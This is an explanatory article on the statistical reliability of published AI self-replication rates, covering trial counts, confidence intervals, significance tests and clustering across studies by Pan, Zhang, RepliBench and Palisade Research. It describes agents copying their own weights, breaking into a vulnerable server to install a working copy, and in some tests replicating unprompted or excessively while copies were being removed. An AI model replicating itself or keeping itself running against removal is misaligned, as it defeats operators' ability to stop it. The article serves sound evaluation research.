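# How reliable are AI self-replication rates? Trial counts, success definitions and task design

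## What do self-replication tests measure, and what rates have they reported?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, self-replication means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human help. Researchers test for this ability because it could make an AI system harder to stop. An operator can stop a program on one machine by switching the machine off, but a program that has spread keeps running until someone finds and disables every copy. Since 2024, several teams have asked AI systems to copy themselves inside closed test environments, or have watched whether they do so unprompted. The share of attempts that succeeded ranges from 0% to 100% across the published results.

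### What happens in a test

Self-replication tests evaluate agents. An agent is a large language model (a program that generates text) connected to tools, such as a command line, that let it act on a computer over many steps. A full copy of an agent needs both its weights and its scaffold. The weights are the files of learned numbers that make up the model. They can be very large. The models tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Palisade Research, include one with about 119 gigabytes of weights. The scaffold, which some papers call the harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and memory.

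In the tests reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the scaffold passes the task to the model. The model writes down how it understands the situation, what is still missing, what it has learned so far, a plan of three steps and one action to take now. The scaffold carries out the action, usually a command, and returns the output to the model, which begins the next round. A copy of the weights on a second machine therefore does nothing until a person or an agent starts a server that runs the model and then starts the scaffold that sends it queries.

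A trial, or run, is one attempt at the task from a freshly reset environment. In the March 2025 tests by Pan and colleagues, the researchers started the agent in a container (roughly, a lightweight virtual machine) and told it to replicate itself in another one. They gave it credentials for the second container but no list of steps. The agent had to gain access, transfer its code and weights, install any missing software, and start both the model's server and the scaffold. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to see whether it answered. The researchers stopped the agent if it had not succeeded within two hours for the larger models or 40 minutes for the smaller ones. They removed both containers before starting the next trial.

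Intermediate steps such as transferring the weights are milestones, and most teams score them separately. The condition that a trial must meet to score as a replication is the success criterion. From these follows the figure that usually reaches the headlines:

replication rate = successful trials ÷ trials counted

The rate is easy to calculate, but the team must first decide what counts as a success and which trials to include, and both decisions affect the result. The rate also doesn't show how many trials were run. Nine successes in ten trials and 90 in 100 both give 90%, but the larger sample gives a much narrower range for the model's true rate.

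### From separate skills to the whole process

John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could replicate itself. Tests on language-model agents date from 2023, when METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new difficulties. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave four simple agents 12 tasks that drew on these abilities. The agents completed only the easiest. Three tasks directly involved replication. One required the agent to install GPT-J, a freely available model, on a rented cloud server. The other two required it to write a new language-model agent and to make that agent restart automatically when its machine restarted.

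These tasks are component tests, which separately measure individual skills that replication needs. In an end-to-end test, the agent must complete every replication step included in the task in a single trial. Early work by AI companies also consisted of component tests. Google DeepMind published a set of "self-proliferation" tasks in 2024. In one of them, according to Pan and colleagues' review of earlier work, the agent had to install Mistral 7B, another freely available model, on a cloud machine and use it to answer a simple question. In another, it had to adapt an existing web-browsing agent to a model already installed on the machine. Neither task required the agent to copy its own weights.

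OpenAI gave GPT-4o similar tasks, including loading an open model on a cloud account and building an authenticated proxy (a relay) for OpenAI's API. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety document for the model, reports a score of 0% across 100 trials. GPT-4o completed some substeps, such as logging in to virtual machines. A few runs also passed the automated grader, but a manual check showed that they had not accomplished the task.

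These results are dated, since they concern models from 2023 and 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the same kind of skill over time, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 lists "simplified self-replication" as one of three areas in its autonomy tasks. Success rates on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still considered the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources.

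In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first of the end-to-end studies compared here, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told two agents to replicate themselves as a running instance on the local device. They chose open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because a commercial model such as OpenAI's o1 runs on the company's servers. An agent built on such a model can copy the scaffold but not the model, and if the company shut down its server, the original and the replica would both stop. In March 2025 the same group extended the work to 32 systems and required the copy to run in a separate container.

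RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in April 2025, returned to scoring the components of replication separately. Its tasks cover four domains: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, deploying the model on new computers and persisting there. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research kept the single end-to-end trial but required the agent to first break into a server that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. To include commercial models, they placed the weights of an open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on the starting machine and had the commercial agents copy those. A success by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 therefore means that Claude installed a working Qwen system on the target machine.

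For a time, the results of such tests also had a formal role in company policy. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer delays releases.

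### Being able to replicate and being inclined to

Self-replication tests can measure capability, which is whether a system can replicate when told to, or propensity, which is whether it does so without being told. The distinction affects how alarming a rate is, because a model that replicates in nine out of ten trials when instructed may never try otherwise. Most of the studies measure capability, and Air and colleagues say explicitly that theirs does. AISI found rising capability and, according to Transformer, no evidence so far that models try to replicate spontaneously.

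Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure something closer to propensity in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They gave ordinary maintenance work to agents running as services on a cluster, a group of machines under common management software. Depending on the setting, an agent had to restore its own workload to a healthy level or keep its service available while an automated process removed running copies. Neither set of instructions mentioned replication, so an agent that made a copy had chosen that solution itself.

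A high replication rate in the workload task may reflect competent maintenance, since a human administrator would often start another copy of an overloaded service. Zhang and colleagues therefore also recorded how often an agent made more copies than the task required. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in 100% of trials of that task, but only Qwen made too many copies, and it did so in every trial. The team then added an instruction not to consume cluster resources, and the replication rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100% to 0%, although the model was presumably as able to make copies as before.

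A model's propensity to refuse can also hide its capability. If a model refuses an instruction to replicate, it fails the trial whether or not it could have succeeded. Palisade therefore calculates its rates from compliant runs, the trials in which the model did not refuse.

### The reported rates

The table lists the five main studies. Its RepliBench entry comes from the summary by Air and colleagues, who report the result as pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

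| Study | Task for the agent | Trials per model | What counted as success | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Replicate itself on the local device | 10 | A live, separate copy with the same functions | Qwen2.5-72B 9/10; Llama-3.1-70B 5/10 |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Replicate itself in a separate container, with credentials supplied | 10 | Model and scaffold run in the new container and answer a greeting | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once |
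| RepliBench, April 2025 | Separate tasks, each covering a part of replication | Score based on ten attempts (pass@10) | Completion of the separate task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 50% pass@10 in 15 of 20 task families |
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2025, later revised | Keep a service healthy or available; no instruction to replicate | 10 in each of two settings | At least one new copy of the service | 0% to 100%, depending on model and setting |
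| Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, May 2026 | Break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy there | 25 to 85 compliant runs | The copy answers queries | Claude Opus 4.6 29/36; Claude Opus 4 2/36 |

Some of these entries omit large differences between systems. In the March 2025 study, the best systems, built on Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B, replicated in 70% of their trials, while 21 of the 32 systems never did. The paper's abstract and main results give 11 successful systems, but its discussion section gives nine. Palisade's results also vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced no working copy in 47 compliant runs, and its successor GPT-5.4 produced 12 in 36. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, produced 16 in 48 using its own weights. The two Claude models in the table came out in May 2025 and February 2026.

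The rates in the last column do not form a single scale, because they count different things. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 can be compared more directly, since both attempted the same task and the same team scored them. But 29/36 counts trials of one model, 11 of 32 counts systems that succeeded at least once in ten trials, and 15 of 20 counts families of tasks. *SOCK* (Chavarria, Raizada and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 65%, close to the 70% of the best systems in the March 2025 study. However, the 65% represents 26 successes among 40 pairings of a model with a task, pooled over eight models, so it does not describe any one of them.

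The same model can have different replication rates in different tests. Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, replicated in five of ten trials when Pan and colleagues told it to copy itself. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it made a copy in seven of ten trials when its service was overloaded, and in none of ten when an outside process was shutting its service down. All three figures may well be correct, because the first measures whether the model can copy itself on command, the second whether it adds a copy to relieve an overload, and the third whether it makes one to keep its service running.

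## How precise is a rate from ten, forty or a few hundred trials?

A replication rate is an estimate subject to sampling error, the chance variation between repeats of the same experiment. If Pan and colleagues repeated their ten trials of Qwen2.5-72B with the same task and scaffold, they might well count eight or ten successes instead of nine. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so two trials that start identically can take different courses.

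The usual way to calculate it is the binomial model. Each trial succeeds with the same probability p, which is the system's true rate on that test, and the outcome of one trial has no influence on the next. The probability of exactly k successes in n trials is then

P(k) = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

A system with a true rate of 70% would succeed nine or ten times in about 15% of ten-trial experiments, and five times or fewer in another 15%. Two systems with the same true rate could therefore produce Qwen2.5-72B's 9/10 and Llama-3.1-70B's 5/10 by chance. The standard deviation of the observed rate (its typical distance from the true rate) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of trials. At a true rate of 70%, this is 14 percentage points with ten trials, 7 with 40 and 2 with 400. A team needs four times as many trials to halve the standard deviation.

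Real tests fit these assumptions only roughly. Resetting the environment after every trial helps keep the trials independent. But Air and colleagues used seven prompt framings in their runs of the Claude and GPT models, so each of those rates averages over framings. If trials that share a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, binomial calculations give too narrow a range. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing games, found that intervals that allowed for this were a median of 4.1 times as wide as intervals that did not.

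### The textbook interval and its failures

Researchers usually express sampling error as a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook version is the Wald interval:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. It also uses the observed rate in place of the unknown true rate to calculate the standard deviation.

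Both steps cause problems in small samples, especially when the rate is near 0% or 100%. For 9/10, the Wald interval runs from 71% to 109%, although a rate can't exceed 100%. For 10/10 and 0/10, the expression under the root is zero, so the interval has no width, as if ten trials had established the rate with certainty. By the binomial formula, if a system's true rate is 90%, the Wald interval from ten trials contains that value in only about 65% of experiments, mainly because all ten trials succeed in 35% of them and the interval is then exactly 100%.

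Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the problem more generally by drawing 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100% and simulating 200 experiments for each, at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Even with 100 results per experiment, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, ran similar simulations with 10 to 250 results and also found the Wald interval among the least accurate methods.

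### The Wilson interval, step by step

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the second step. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed rate, with the standard deviation calculated from p itself:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

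For Qwen2.5-72B, n is 10, p̂ is 0.9 and z² is 3.84. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The divisor is 1 + 3.84/10 = 1.384.
2. The centre is (0.9 + 3.84/20) ÷ 1.384 = 1.092 ÷ 1.384 = 0.789.
3. The expression under the root is 0.09/10 + 3.84/400 = 0.0186, and its root is 0.136.
4. The half-width is 1.96 × 0.136 ÷ 1.384 = 0.193.
5. The limits are 0.789 − 0.193 and 0.789 + 0.193, or about 60% and 98%.

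The centre is 79% rather than 90% because the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%. Anglin explains that this is close to adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data. The correction matters a great deal with ten trials but very little with 400.

Two other intervals are common. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, is calculated directly from the binomial probabilities. For 9/10, it runs from 55% to 99.7%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, nine or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and if it were at the upper limit, nine or fewer would. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but its intervals are often wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start,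 k successes in n trials lead to a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution for the true rate. For 9/10, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 59% to 98%. Someone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which the non-Bayesian intervals don't allow.

The table shows Wald and Wilson confidence intervals for rates from three of the studies. The first two rows come from the December 2024 tests by Pan and colleagues, the third from their March 2025 tests and the rest from Air and colleagues.

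| System | Successes / trials | Observed rate | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9/10 | 90% | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5/10 | 50% | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% |
| Mistral-Large-2411 | 7/10 | 70% | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29/36 | 81% | 68% to 93% | 65% to 90% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16/48 | 33% | 20% to 47% | 22% to 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12/36 | 33% | 18% to 49% | 20% to 50% |
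| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9/47 | 19% | 8% to 30% | 10% to 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2/36 | 6% | −2% to 13% | 2% to 18% |
| GPT-5 | 0/47 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8% |

An interval of this kind depends only on the number of successes and the number of trials, so the values for ten trials apply to any test of that size. A robotics paper, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), gives the Wilson interval for every result from 0/10 to 10/10, and its figures for 9/10 and 5/10 match those above. With ten trials, the interval is often more than 40 percentage points wide. For the systems that succeeded at least once in 36 to 48 trials, it is 16 to 30 points wide.

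Sampling error at a given number of trials is greatest when the true success rate is 50%, so a rate above 50% doesn't reduce the role of chance in the way Pan and colleagues argued in December 2024. Llama-3.1-70B also scored exactly 50%, not above it. Their main conclusion still holds, because a single genuine success is enough to show that a system can replicate under the conditions of the test. The lower limits of 60% and 24% also make it very unlikely that either system succeeds only as a rare fluke, though the trials don't establish how often each one succeeds.

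### What zero successes can rule out

A system that can self-replicate may still fail every trial, so a rate of 0% does not prove inability. In the March 2025 tests by Pan and colleagues, 21 of 32 systems failed all ten of their trials. A system with true rate p fails n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so a system with a true rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten. Of 21 such systems, about seven would score 0/10 on average.

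The exact interval works backwards from the failures to the highest true rate compatible with them. For a two-sided 95% interval, that rate solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p = 31%. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both end at about 28%. So none of the 21 results rules out a true success rate of one in four. "11 of 32 systems could replicate" is better read as "at least 11", since more trials might have produced successes in others. Pooling the failures into 0/210 would not settle the matter, because the 21 systems were selected for having scored zero.

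A perfect score from ten trials is also imprecise. Some of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested replicated in all ten trials, but the exact interval for 10/10 extends down to 69%.

After n trials without a success, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate, p, at about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is approximately 3/n. The limit is 6.4% for GPT-5, which had no success in 47 runs, and 3.5% for GPT-5.1, which had none in 85 compliant runs.

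The 3/n shortcut applies only when there are zero successes (or, mirrored, zero failures). It gives a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the full 5% error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper bound to about 3.7/n, or 4.3% for GPT-5.1. The shortcut is also a poor approximation for small n. With ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact one-sided bound is 26%. Like the other formulas, it assumes independent trials, so 85 failures that share one cause, such as a fault in the test, provide much less information than the formula implies.

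Near zero, the exact method is safer than the Wilson interval, whose coverage can fall well below 95%. If the true rate is 1.75%, the Wilson interval from ten trials contains it only when all ten fail, because a single success raises the lower limit to 1.8%. Its coverage is therefore about 84%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, recommends Wilson intervals but overstates their coverage, describing it as close to 95% even with three trials and extreme rates.

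### Which of the reported differences exceed chance?

Readers tend to use the rates to judge whether one model replicates more often than another, or whether an open model has caught up with a commercial one. The difference between two rates includes the sampling error of both, so it is less precise than either rate alone. Two confidence intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference is statistically significant, so checking for overlap is not a reliable test.

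Fisher's exact test suits small counts. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had 14 successes in 20 trials combined. If the two systems have the same true rate, every way of distributing those successes over the trials is equally likely. Of the 38,760 ways, 2,730 give Qwen nine or more. Doubling that share to include equally uneven splits in favour of Llama gives a p-value of 0.14, meaning that equally capable systems would show a gap at least this large in 14% of such experiments. By the usual threshold of 5%, ten trials each do not establish that Qwen is the better replicator.

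An interval for the difference gives more information than the p-value. Newcombe's method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as an improvement on the Wald version, combines the Wilson limits of the two rates. If the lower limits are l₁ and l₂ and the upper limits u₁ and u₂, the interval for the difference d = p̂₁ − p̂₂ runs

from d − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²) to d + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

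| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval for the difference | Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (9/10) and Llama-3.1-70B (5/10) | 40 | −0.2 to 68 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (16/48) and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (9/47) | 14 | −4 to 31 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (9/47) and Claude Opus 4 (2/36) | 14 | −2 to 28 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (16/48) and GPT-5.4 (12/36) | 0 | −20 to 19 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (9/47) and GPT-5 (0/47) | 19 | 8 to 33 | 0.003 |
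| GPT-5.4 (12/36) and GPT-5 (0/47) | 33 | 18 to 50 | below 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (29/36) and Claude Opus 4 (2/36) | 75 | 55 to 85 | below 0.001 |

Sampling error does not undermine Air and colleagues' central claim about progress, because the rises from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 are both far too large to be due to chance. Among the Claude models, nearly all of the demonstrable gain came between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 6 of 37 compliant runs, which does not clearly differ from Opus 4's 2 of 36 (p = 0.26).

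The paper's claims about open-weight models are less secure. It says that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B exceeds both Opus 4 and GPT-5, but only the comparison with GPT-5 is clear. It also says that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4 because both have an observed rate of 33%, but either model's true rate could be nearly 20 points higher than the other's. A high p-value means that the test found no difference, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. The text compares only the percentages, although the paper's comparison chart shows 95% Wilson intervals. Those intervals would satisfy the minimum for statistical uncertainty in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations.

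Comparing many models adds another source of error. Air and colleagues' ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten had the same true rate, a 5% threshold could still yield about two "significant" differences. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it here to 0.0011. The differences in the last two rows of the table remain significant at that threshold, but the difference between Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and GPT-5 does not. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, lists the handling of multiple comparisons among the points evaluators should explain.

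In the March 2025 study, Pan and colleagues report that the success rate rises from 10% to 70% as models grow from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters. The difference between 1/10 and 7/10 is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.02), but these are the two ends of a range of results from 32 systems, and a 32-billion-parameter model also reached 70%. Analysing all the systems together would test the trend better than comparing its end points.

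### The dispute over the central limit theorem

The choice of formula can decide whether a difference counts as significant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, with intervals of ±1.96 standard errors around the score. For two independently tested models, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, this gives a difference of 40 ± 36 points, or 4 to 76. That interval excludes zero, so the difference would count as significant, whereas it is not significant by Fisher's test and Newcombe's interval narrowly includes zero.

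Miller's advice assumes a large number of questions, and his examples are mostly benchmarks with thousands, the smallest having 164. Bowyer and colleagues agree with him on the main points: evaluations need error bars, related questions need special treatment, and a comparison on the same questions should use the paired results. Miller considers the central limit theorem sufficient and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, generally unnecessary. But Bowyer and colleagues find that both methods understate the uncertainty of small evaluations, and they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate and Bayesian intervals for a difference between rates.

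With uniform priors, their Bayesian method also gives a probability of about 97% that Qwen2.5-72B has a higher true replication rate than Llama-3.1-70B. The p-value of 0.14 from Fisher's test looks like much weaker evidence, partly because it covers differences in both directions, while the remaining 3% covers only one. Fisher's test is also conservative, since its p-values tend to be too large in small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that it corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with very pessimistic priors. Qwen probably replicates more often than Llama, but ten trials each are too few to be confident of it or to say by how much.

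For replication tests, the case for Bowyer and colleagues' position is strong. Wilson intervals take no extra effort, and at 0/47 or 9/10 the Wald interval is plainly wrong. The two intervals quickly become more similar as the rate moves toward the middle of the scale. For 16/48, they differ by about two percentage points at the lower end and hardly at all at the upper. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the central limit theorem becomes safe to use, because that depends on the data.

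In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) agrees that existing advice mostly assumes large benchmarks, and also warns against bootstrap intervals for small samples. But his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results, which would exclude every ten-trial replication rate. This threshold is a cautious choice based loosely on simulations, and it seems too strict for a single rate. If the true rate is 90%, the Wilson interval from ten trials contains it in 93% of experiments, so the interval is wide but reliable, and more useful to a reader than a bare "9/10". Arawjo also reports that a Bayesian method for paired pass-or-fail results deteriorates above roughly 125 items. That qualifies Bowyer and colleagues' assurance that their methods do no worse in large samples, but it matters little for replication rates, because separate trials of two models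 have no natural pairs: nothing links the third trial of one model to the third trial of the other.

### How many trials would be enough?

A team can work out the number of trials before it starts. To estimate one rate to within a margin d on either side, it needs approximately

n = z² × p(1 − p)/d²

If the true replication rate is 50%, which requires the most trials, a team needs about 96 trials to estimate it within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 384 to estimate it within 5. If the true rate is 90%, the team needs about 35 and 138 trials for the same margins. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 trials without a success, by the rule of three.

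Comparisons require a further choice, the statistical power, which is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Miller's formula for the number of questions separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to one question. A replication test usually has a single task, so the first part drops out, and the number of trials per model becomes

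n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

for 80% power and a 5% threshold. To tell a true rate of 20% from one of 33%, a team needs about 180 trials of each model, and somewhat more, around 190, if it uses Fisher's test. With 48 trials each, roughly the size of Air and colleagues' samples for their Qwen models, the power is only about 30%. The absence of a clear difference between 16/48 and 9/47 is therefore unsurprising even if the smaller model really is better. Ten trials fare no better with a much larger gap. If the true rates were exactly 90% and 50%, Fisher's test on ten trials each would reach significance in about 30% of experiments.

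Published advice on how many runs to use can mislead here, because a "run" may be a pass through a whole benchmark rather than a single trial. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) advises about nine such runs per agent to detect an improvement of 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point. A benchmark's average score varies far less than the outcome of one trial, so 36 replication trials cannot detect a difference of even 10 points.

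Large samples are feasible, at least for some teams. Air and colleagues report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they ran over 1,000 experiments. They spread these over several models, targets, prompts and set-ups, and many ended in refusals, so no model had more than 85 compliant runs against the first target. A team that mainly wanted to rank two models could have run a few hundred trials of each with the same effort.

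## When are hundreds of trials worth fewer than they seem?

The total number of trials in a study is usually much larger than the number behind any one of its rates. In their March 2025 paper, Pan and colleagues refer to "hundreds of experimental trials". They tested 32 systems ten times each, for a total of 320 trials, so each system's replication rate is based on only ten. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, but their main results for ten models against the first target come from 618 of them. Only 428 of those were compliant runs, with between 25 and 85 per model.

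The larger total matters for a different figure, such as the overall rate across all the systems. Even then, 320 trials of 32 systems provide less information than 320 trials of 320 systems, because trials of the same system tend to have similar results.

### How clustering reduces the information in a sample

Trials are clustered when groups of them share something that affects the outcome, such as the model, the task or the prompt. If one system has failed nine times, its tenth trial will probably fail too, so that trial provides less information about systems in general than a first trial of a new system would.

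The loss depends on cluster size and the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same cluster. Trials in a cluster are no more alike than any others when ρ is 0, and all have the same outcome when ρ is 1.

Suppose n trials form c independent clusters of m trials each, so n = c × m. Each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0, and the average true success rate over all clusters is p.

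1. One trial has variance p(1 − p), and two trials from the same cluster have covariance ρ × p(1 − p).
2. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A cluster has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. The variance of its number of successes is therefore m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].
3. The variance for all c clusters is c times as large. Dividing by n² turns the variance of the total into the variance of the observed rate:

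Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the ordinary binomial variance. The part inside the brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

For 320 trials in clusters of ten, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample size is 320/5.5, or about 58, and a confidence interval for the overall rate should be about 2.3 times as wide as the binomial formula gives. The ρ of 0.5 is an illustrative assumption. It would apply if half the systems succeeded in about 15% of trials and the other half in about 85%. The systems tested by Pan and colleagues could not have a ρ much above 0.6, even if all 11 that succeeded had reached the top rate of 70%.

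*SOCK*'s 26 successes in 40 pairings are also pooled this way. With an average of five pairings per model and ρ again at 0.5, the 40 pairings would be worth about 13 independent trials.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive an equivalent formula by splitting the total variance into a part between tasks and a part within them, with ρ as the share between tasks. They simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found an average success rate of 48%. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 runs as independent, but 7.3 points when they accounted for the grouping of runs by task. The 400 runs therefore gave about as much precision as 47 independent ones.

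### How often do repeated runs agree?

Studies that run an agent several times on the same task give some idea of a realistic ρ. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent that used GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly four tasks in ten.

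They also ran three models three times per task:

| Model | Average success rate | Succeeded in all three runs | Expected if every task had the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% | 13% |

The last column multiplies the average rate by itself three times. The observed figures are far higher because an agent finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. These figures imply a ρ of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 between runs of the same task, so 0.5 is not an extreme assumption when the clusters are different tasks. That value may be too high when the clusters are different wordings of one task, which probably differ less in difficulty.

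Runs of the same task can end differently even when a model chooses its words deterministically. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three smaller models this way. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two models and fell for the third, from 22% to 17%, and all three still solved some tasks in some runs but not others.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement between runs by calculating (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the results. The score is 1 if all runs of a task have the same outcome and 0 if half succeed. In replication trials, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, which gives a score of 0.37, while GPT-5 failed all 47, which gives a score of 1. A high score can simply mean that a system always fails, so agreement should be reported with the success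 rate. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a related measure, which records whether separate sets of runs favour the same way of recovering from a failure. One model reached 85.4% agreement with a success rate of 1.4%, because all the recovery methods usually failed together.

### The rate on one task and the rate on tasks of its kind

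Whether clustering matters depends on what the rate is meant to describe. It may describe performance on this exact task with this exact prompt, or across tasks or prompts of this kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the distinction. NIST's announcement of the guide, *New Report*, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

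For the exact task, repeated trials are enough, and a team can make the estimate as precise as it likes by running more of them. For tasks of this kind, the variance of the estimate is

(variance between tasks)/(number of tasks) + (average variance within a task)/(total number of trials)

More trials reduce only the second term. Pan and colleagues' main test consists of one task, so the first term would stay the same size however many trials they ran. A team would have to vary the task even to estimate that term.

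Ignoring the first term can make an interval far too narrow. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* tested this in simulations based on its own benchmark of mobile apps. When it resampled only the repeated runs, its 95% intervals contained the true overall rate 17% of the time. Also resampling the data, visual themes and starting screens raised that to 56%, and adding the task templates raised it to 95%. The first figure was so low because repeating a run rarely changed the result. The agent always failed in about 68% of configurations and always succeeded in about 32%.

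Teams can also overstate their uncertainty. NIST notes that the usual standard error treats the questions as random draws, which makes intervals for benchmark accuracy wider than necessary. A team that wants only the average over a fixed set of prompts, with a fixed number of trials for each, does not have to allow for prompts it never used.

### What can pooling over prompts hide?

Air and colleagues used 22 prompt variants. Twenty-one of them combine one of seven framings, which are different ways of presenting the job to the agent, with one of three versions of the replication instructions. In the last variant, the agent must also start the next replication from the new copy. The 36 compliant runs of Claude Opus 4.6 cover only the seven framings, with about five runs for each.

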